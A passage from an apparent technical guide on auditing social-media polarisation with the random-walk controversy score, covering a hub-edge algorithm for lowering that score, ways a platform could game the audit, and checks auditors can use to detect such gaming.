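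*I*_w = ∫ *I*_h d*I*_p

which is the area under the curve when *I*_h is plotted against *I*_p. It is large if the network had already segregated by the time opinions split.

Suppose both indices start at 0 and end at 0.9. If homophily is 0.8 and polarisation is 0.1 at an intermediate reading, the area is about 0.72. If those two values are swapped, the area is about 0.09. Zhao and colleagues classed values of 0.6 or more as segregation before polarisation. An auditor could approximate the index by rebuilding the graph and surveying the same users every few months. Because the 0.6 threshold comes from simulated data, the auditor should compare the index between groups or periods rather than apply the threshold.

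Simulated societies that segregated first almost always ended in consensus if users never reposted, but a significant proportion ended polarised if users did. Reposts spread small differences of opinion that would otherwise have faded, and clusters of users became stuck in their positions. If the real world works in a similar way, a high RWC combined with unchanged opinions could precede either consensus or polarisation, and researchers would have to measure again later to find out which.

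### Lowering the score without changing most feeds

If a regulator judges a platform by RWC, the platform has a reason to lower the number as cheaply as it can. Garimella and colleagues worked out an efficient way to do so in their paper on connecting opposing views, although their aim was to reduce controversy and not to pass an audit. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fix the sides and the hubs.
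2. List every missing edge between a hub on one side and a hub on the other, in both directions.
3. Calculate how much each edge would lower the score if it were the only addition.
4. Add the edges with the largest reductions.

With ten hubs per side, the algorithm scores at most 200 edges, compared with about 2.6 million in a search of all possible edges in the smallest network, which had 1,610 accounts. Because it scores each edge separately, it can pick several whose effects overlap, so the combined reduction may be smaller than the individual reductions suggest.

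Garimella and colleagues tested the hub-only algorithm on ten controversial Twitter topics, increasing the number of edges by up to 2 per cent. An exhaustive step-by-step search lowered the random-walk controversy (RWC) score most, but the hub-only algorithm came close on some topics. Three existing methods for making networks more compact did much worse. In a separate test, adding 50 edges between randomly chosen high-degree accounts on opposite sides lowered the score more than any combination that involved ordinary accounts.

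Many of the edges that would reduce the controversy score most were unrealistic as endorsements. For the debate on US healthcare reform, the algorithm suggested that Mitt Romney endorse Barack Obama. A second version therefore multiplied each reduction by the estimated probability that the user would accept the suggestion. It chose less famous pairs, such as a gun-control organisation and a conservative radio host, and reduced the score by only slightly less.

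A platform can change an exposure graph without anyone's agreement, for example by putting Obama's posts in Romney's feed. In the two star-shaped networks described earlier, where every ordinary user sees only their own side's leader, the formula from that paper gives a score of 0.92 when the walk has a 15 per cent chance of restarting. Changing only the leaders' feeds lowers this score. It falls to 0.14 if each leader's feed is filled with the other leader's posts, and to 0.59 if the other leader supplies only a tenth of the feed and the leader's own followers supply the rest.

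This trick does not work on the original version of RWC, because its walks stop at the first hub, but a platform can lower that score in another way. The first invented feed took 70 per cent of its posts from own-side hubs and scored 0.50. If the platform replaces half of those posts with posts by ordinary users on the same side, the score drops to 0.29, even though 70 per cent of the posts people see still come from their own side.

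Several precautions make such manipulation harder or easier to spot:

- **Stop walks at hubs, and report the share of own-side posts as well.** A platform can lower either number cheaply, but lowering both requires it to change what ordinary users see.
- **Publish the distribution of user scores.** If the network-wide score falls and the typical user's does not, the change affects only a few accounts.
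- **Run the algorithm in reverse.** The auditor removes the 20 edges between hubs that lower the score most, from both the audited and the baseline graph, and rescores them. If the improvement disappears, it depended on those edges.
- **Keep the hub list and audit dates from the platform.** The auditor can deposit them with the regulator beforehand, which also prevents the auditor from choosing them after seeing the results.
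- **Compare the platform's logs with feeds that users have recorded.** Posts placed where nobody scrolls would lower a score based on delivery but would be missing from the recordings.

### Diagnosing a mismatch

The table lists combinations of results an auditor may see, along with the causes to test first. More than one cause can apply.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
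| RWC rises, share of own-side posts stays flat | Users reach their own side's hubs sooner | Rescore with a fixed hub list and other numbers of hubs |
| RWC stays flat, share of own-side posts rises | More posts from ordinary users on the same side | Compute the adaptive E-I index |
| Raw RWC rises, corrected RWC does not | A sparser graph, or more attention for a few accounts | Match impressions per user and compare the null means |
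| Network is dense and reciprocal, but politically mixed | Accounts that follow thousands of others | Shuffle links with degrees preserved, and label a sample of accounts by hand |
| RWC and own-side share both rise, feelings do not change | Too few people surveyed, too little time, or no effect | Compare the survey's interval with the smallest effect that matters, then survey again later |
| Policy views shift, RWC stays flat or falls | The feed favours one side for everyone | Compare the left-right balance of each side's feed with the baseline |
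| Feelings change, RWC and own-side share do not | A change in tone | Measure hostility in a sample of posts from both feeds |
| RWC falls, dislike of the other side grows | The feed shows users the other side's provocateurs | Read and rate the posts that cross between sides |
| RWC falls, most user scores do not change | A few new edges between hubs | Remove the most influential edges and rescore |
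| RWC and own-side share rise only after new labelling | Fewer label errors | Rescore both feeds with one fixed set of labels |
| RWC, own-side share and dislike of the other side all rise | The feed may be deepening the division | Repeat in other communities, with users assigned to feeds at random |
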